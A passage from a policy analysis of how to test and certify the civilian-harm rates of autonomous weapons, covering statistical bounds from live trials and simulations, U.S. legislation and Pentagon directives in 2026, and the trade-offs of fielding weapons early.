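To make this comparison from test data, officials would need good estimates for both weapons. Suppose the supervised weapon harms a civilian in 1 of 1,000 engagements and the unsupervised one in 1 of 2,000. Testers would need about 37,000 engagements with each weapon to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each weapon completed 600 trials without harming a civilian, the results would not show which was safer. The secretary could still declare the unsupervised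 weapon safer, because the exception specifies no level of confidence. Combat records for the supervised weapon may not help much, because the coalition recorded so few harmful strikes in Iraq.

The exception may also be broader than its sponsors intended. It exempts a weapon from the bill's general policy and review requirements, and the bill's testing requirements apply only to systems covered by that policy. On a plain reading, the bill would never require a weapon that qualified once to be verified again, or to be retested after changes. The Pentagon's own directive would still apply, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

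For other weapons, verification would last three years. This is stricter than the directive, which sets no expiry date for approvals. But the bill would treat any "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified, and that clause gives no measure of similarity.

Suppose a classifier makes a dangerous mistake on 1 image in 10,000. A retrained version could agree with it on 999 images in 1,000 and still make dangerous mistakes ten times as often. The new version would run on the same computer in the same airframe, and an official could reasonably call it similar to the old one. The bill requires tests to make sure that changes have not degraded "critical safety features", but a test of 500 random scenarios would have only a 39% chance of revealing even one failure at the higher rate. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 scenarios.

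Testers can save some work by comparing the old and retrained versions directly. They could run both on 30,000 fresh recordings of real scenes and have people examine only the 30 or so where the versions disagree. If none of those disagreements is a new dangerous mistake, retraining has added at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate on scenes of that kind. This check doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so any estimate of the retrained version's total failure rate still depends on the evidence for the old version.

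The directive handles changes more carefully than the bill's clause on variants. It requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Somebody still has to decide whether a retrained model has changed that much. Both texts also require tests to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. This is useful when a fault appears in use, but each correction produces a version with little or no test record of its own.

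### Where the rules stand

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, but does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Trump's order calls for rigorous oversight without specifying who would provide it. Senator Ruben Gallego told the defence secretary that the rewrite of the directive would increase the risk of harm to civilians. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, is less concerned. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. But a weapon that reliably destroys its targets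 can still harm bystanders.

The directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve them. It doesn't require a human operator in the loop for every attack, although the same article quotes a Pentagon official who described the directive as keeping one there.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. Liang reports that this draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the missing data. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

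The House passed its version in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a compromise by 3 January 2027.

Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget by mid-November, so the cut was still a proposal. If it goes through, the office will have to check more weapons with much less money.

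### Reusing a safety review

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced, the armed services may not put a counter-drone weapon through a second safety review if its configuration and use case are unchanged. The only exception is a material change that brings a new risk. Officials must also grant interim or conditional approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk.

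Reusing a review loses nothing if the system and its surroundings stay the same, but it can be hard to decide what counts as the same use case. Suppose tests in a desert show that an interceptor brings drones down without hurting anybody, and commanders at a base beside a busy road then want to use it. The threat and the equipment are the same, but the falling drone may now land on a car. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the rule as requiring officials to use existing approvals and test results to help commanders who face the same threat. But whether the review carries over safely depends at least as much on who lives under the flight path as on the threat.

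Officials who reject a request must send a written explanation to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Delay is a real risk if drones are attacking a base. But the extra paperwork for rejections could push doubtful cases towards approval, even though the memorandum does not authorise compromises to public safety.

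### The Pentagon's advice to testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers more practical help, mainly to independent government test teams. It identifies many of the problems in the earlier cases. Requirements are often incomplete or impossible to test, and data can be unrealistic or unavailable. Nobody knows how opaque components will perform in untested situations. Removing the operator also shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

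The recommended methods include adversarial testing, extensive simulation, and exercises that combine real equipment with simulated forces. Test teams can also use runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the running system and intervenes if it leaves its safe limits. They can assemble the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Testing continues as the system changes, including after the military accepts it.

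The guidebook also covers quantified risks, so a team that follows it could give the approving officials a failure rate. But the guidebook is advice, so it does not require those officials to refuse a weapon whose failure rate is too high.

It does not cover decision aids that do not physically act, which probably include Maven, the platform that recommended the Minab school as a target. Directive 3000.09 likewise covers only weapon systems. An army could follow both documents closely when it tests a missile and still fire it at the wrong location because of an error in a separate program.

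### Numerical limits elsewhere

Other fields set numerical limits, but they don't all show compliance in the same way. Armies could check the 1% limit on duds by firing 299 bomblets, because finding no duds among them would give 95% confidence that the limit is met. For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues quote a limit of 1 in 10,000 per item. Checking that would take about 30,000 items, which is practical for a machine that picks up thousands a day.

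Demonstrating the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft makers therefore measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination would occur. If a valve and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method works for parts that engineers can test separately and that wear out for well-understood reasons. It doesn't carry over to several programs, or several neural networks, doing the same job, for the reasons given in Butler and Finelli's argument about redundant software.

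A numerical limit for learned weapons would need an accepted way to prove that a weapon meets it. If Congress set the limit at 1 in a million by law and demanded live trials, no learned munition would pass. If it allowed any kind of evidence, manufacturers would meet the limit with simulations. Congress could instead let the officials who approve each weapon set the limit, but require them to record the rate they accepted, its unit, the conditions, the software version and the evidence. Investigators could then compare that rate with the rate of harm in use.

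### One munition, three kinds of test

A hypothetical munition flies over an area, looks for armoured vehicles with a trained classifier, and attacks one. Testers release it 600 times on a range where dummies stand in for civilians. They also do 10,000 hardware-in-the-loop runs, in which the real guidance computer receives artificial sensor signals and steers a simulated munition. Finally, they run 10 million rollouts entirely in software. No test harms a civilian, real or simulated.

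| Test | Runs without harm | Upper confidence bound | Events in 10,000 uses at that bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live trials | 600 | 0.5% | 50 | The whole munition, in range conditions |
| Hardware in the loop | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | The real computer, with simulated signals and flight |
| Rollouts | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 0.003 | The software, inside the simulator |

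A manufacturer can validly combine all 10,010,600 runs to claim a bound of 3 in 10 million only if the system fails at the same rate in all three tests, and nobody has shown that it does. The 600 live trials would hardly matter to the combined bound, since leaving them out would change it by less than a hundredth of one percent.

Suppose that hot metal roofs sometimes look like vehicles to the real sensor, causing the munition to hit an occupied house in 1 of 1,000 real engagements. Neither simulator includes this effect, so the munition passes all the simulated tests. It also has a 55% chance of passing the 600 live trials, even if the range has such roofs at their normal frequency. The true rate would be more than 3,000 times the manufacturer's bound.

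Adding the three bounds is no better. If testers use rollouts to cover software failures, hardware runs to cover computer failures, and live trials to cover all other failures, the bounds sum to 0.53%. This is slightly worse than the bound from the live trials alone, because the live trials still contribute their full 0.5%. Each bound also has its own chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that all three hold falls from 95% to 85%.

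The simulations can improve the live result if engineers can defend a limit on how much the simulator understates harm, which is the ratio from the section on simulator fidelity. If harm is at most ten times as likely in the world as in the hardware runs, the bound for real use is 0.3%. If it is at most 1,000 times as likely as in the rollouts, the bound is 0.03%. A factor of 1,000 would cover many errors in wind or braking, but no factor would cover the metal roofs, because the simulated rate of harm there is zero and the real rate is 1 in 1,000.

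Without such an assumption, the programme can certify only that, at 95% confidence, this version of the munition harms civilians in no more than 1 in 200 engagements. This bound holds if engagements in use resemble the live trials and the dummies look like people to the munition's sensor.

Testers could gather more live evidence without destroying more munitions by carrying the sensor and computer under an aircraft over real towns and recording which objects the munition would have attacked. A few weeks of flights could cover thousands of streets, and would probably have found the metal roofs. Views from the same flight share the same weather and light, so they would count as fewer independent trials than the number of views. The flights also wouldn't show whether the munition hits the target it has selected.

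### Narrower claims

If the evidence can't show that the rate of harm is low everywhere, the army can restrict where it uses the weapon. Suppose all 600 live trials had dummies within the danger area, and the army permits attacks only in places where civilians are within that area in at most 2% of engagements. The munition can harm civilians only in those engagements, so the upper bound on harm per engagement falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 without further trials.

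The 2% figure then needs its own evidence, and drone footage alone may not be enough, as the attack on the Razzo family showed. If civilians are actually present in 20% of engagements, the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. The restriction must also work in practice. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to stop or consult an operator if it can't stay within its permitted time and area. But a munition that navigates by satellite may not detect that it has left the area if the enemy is jamming the satellite signal.

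Limits on target type can be harder to enforce. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatter to hide before it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks. Tests against a formation in open ground would also be poor evidence of how the swarm would behave among houses.

Safeguards can also lower the rate. Suppose the classifier wrongly selects a civilian in 1 of 1,000 engagements, and a second detector that should veto such attacks fails in 1 of 1,000. If the failures are independent, civilians come to harm once in a million engagements. In general,

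P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

The second factor can be far higher than the detector's overall failure rate. Suppose both devices fail only in fog, which covers 1% of engagements, and each fails in 10% of foggy engagements. Each then fails once in 1,000 engagements overall. Even if their failures are independent within the fog, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of engagements, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

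Testers can measure the second factor by running the detector on cases where the classifier failed. If the detector vetoes all 300 cases in a random sample, it misses at most 1% of such failures, and the joint rate is at most about 1 in 100,000. Collecting 300 natural failures would take about 300,000 engagements, so testers would probably need recordings or simulation. Cases from an adversarial search are easier to get, but the detector's miss rate on them may differ from its rate on natural failures.

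Safeguards of different kinds are more likely to fail independently. Fog that obscures a camera's picture also hinders an operator looking at that picture, but it doesn't affect a mechanical timer that disarms the munition. Different safeguards can still fail together if they rely on the same bad information. A list of protected sites would not have saved the Minab school if staff had compiled it from the same outdated database as the target list.

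The army can also begin with a small number of uses and monitor the results. Suppose it uses the munition in 1,000 engagements under conditions like those of the trials and records no harm.

| Share of harmful strikes that the army detects | Bound after 600 trials and 1,000 uses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 0.27% |
| 3% (the rough estimate for Iraq) | 0.48% |

If the army detects only 3% of harmful strikes, 1,000 uses provide about as much evidence as 30 trials, and the original bound of 0.5% barely changes. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring, but for changes in surroundings, data and use that might cause failures. Staged use also needs people who can reach the strike site and find out who died.

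### An enemy who adapts

All these bounds average over a mix of situations, which an enemy can change after learning how the munition works. If the munition attacks large vehicles with hot engines, the enemy may park its launchers among buses, or heat an empty lorry beside a block of flats as a decoy. Situations that were rare in the trials then become common, even though the munition's software stays the same. The enemy may do this without wanting civilians to die, because its forces are more likely to survive where the munition performs badly.

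Suppose the testers had divided their 600 trials equally among four situations. The bound of 0.5% applies to the average over all four, but an enemy who can choose the situation will choose the worst one, which only 150 trials covered. At 95% confidence, a bound that holds for all four situations at once is about 2.9% for each. With 20 situations and 30 trials of each, it is about 18%. Protecting against the enemy's choice therefore takes several times as many trials, and even those cover only the situations on the testers' list.

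The directive's requirement to test against adaptive enemies is sound, but a test can only include countermeasures that somebody has thought of. A red team, which plays the enemy, could spend a few months looking for ways to fool a copy of the munition. Its successes would reveal faults and suggest which situations need more trials, but they wouldn't give a failure rate, for the same reason that the adversarial search against ACAS X didn't. If the team found nothing, that would be reassuring only to the extent that the team was as inventive as the real enemy.

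A real enemy also has more time and can learn from watching hundreds of attacks, while the approval rests on tests from before the war. Three years is therefore a long time for a verification to last. Under the directive, a substantial change in expected countermeasures can lead to a new review, which fits the problem better than a fixed date. This approach depends on soldiers reporting new tactics quickly and on somebody having the authority to suspend the weapon while testers investigate.

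### Fielding before the rate is known

Advocates of faster approval point to the risks of delay. A spokesperson said the counter-drone task force will not accept slow bureaucracy in the face of a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but it also states that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas.

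There is also a humanitarian argument for fielding early, which is that an army need not prove a harm rate of 1 in a million to justify replacing a much worse weapon. Suppose its current bomb harms civilians in 1 of 50 strikes, and it will make 1,000 strikes with either weapon. It should expect about 20 harmful strikes with the current bomb and at most five with the new munition, whose harm rate has an upper bound of 1 in 200. Another 2,400 live trials without harm would lower that bound to 1 in 1,000, but if the army made its 1,000 strikes with the old bomb in the meantime, the delay would cause at least 15 more harmful strikes.

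This argument is sound if its assumptions hold, including that the number of strikes stays the same. If the new munition is cheap and easy to use, the army may make 5,000 strikes instead of 1,000. At the upper bound, 25 of those would harm civilians, compared with 20 of 1,000 strikes with the old bomb. Gallego fears a similar effect on a larger scale, telling NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. The Pentagon plans to use more autonomous weapons. It wants cheap unmanned systems that it can produce at scale, and a new Autonomous Warfare Command that begins work by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

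Another objection is that a thousand copies of the same munition share the same classifier and may all make the same mistake on the first morning, whereas when one bomber crew misreads a scene, other crews may read it correctly. At the pace of the first day of the war with Iran, monitoring could identify a fault only after many copies had repeated it.

The case for early use is strongest when waiting is dangerous and few civilians are nearby, as with a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles far out at sea. The directive already exempts many defensive systems of this kind from senior review. The case is much weaker for a munition that searches a town for vehicles, because the army can often postpone the attack or use a weapon it understands better.
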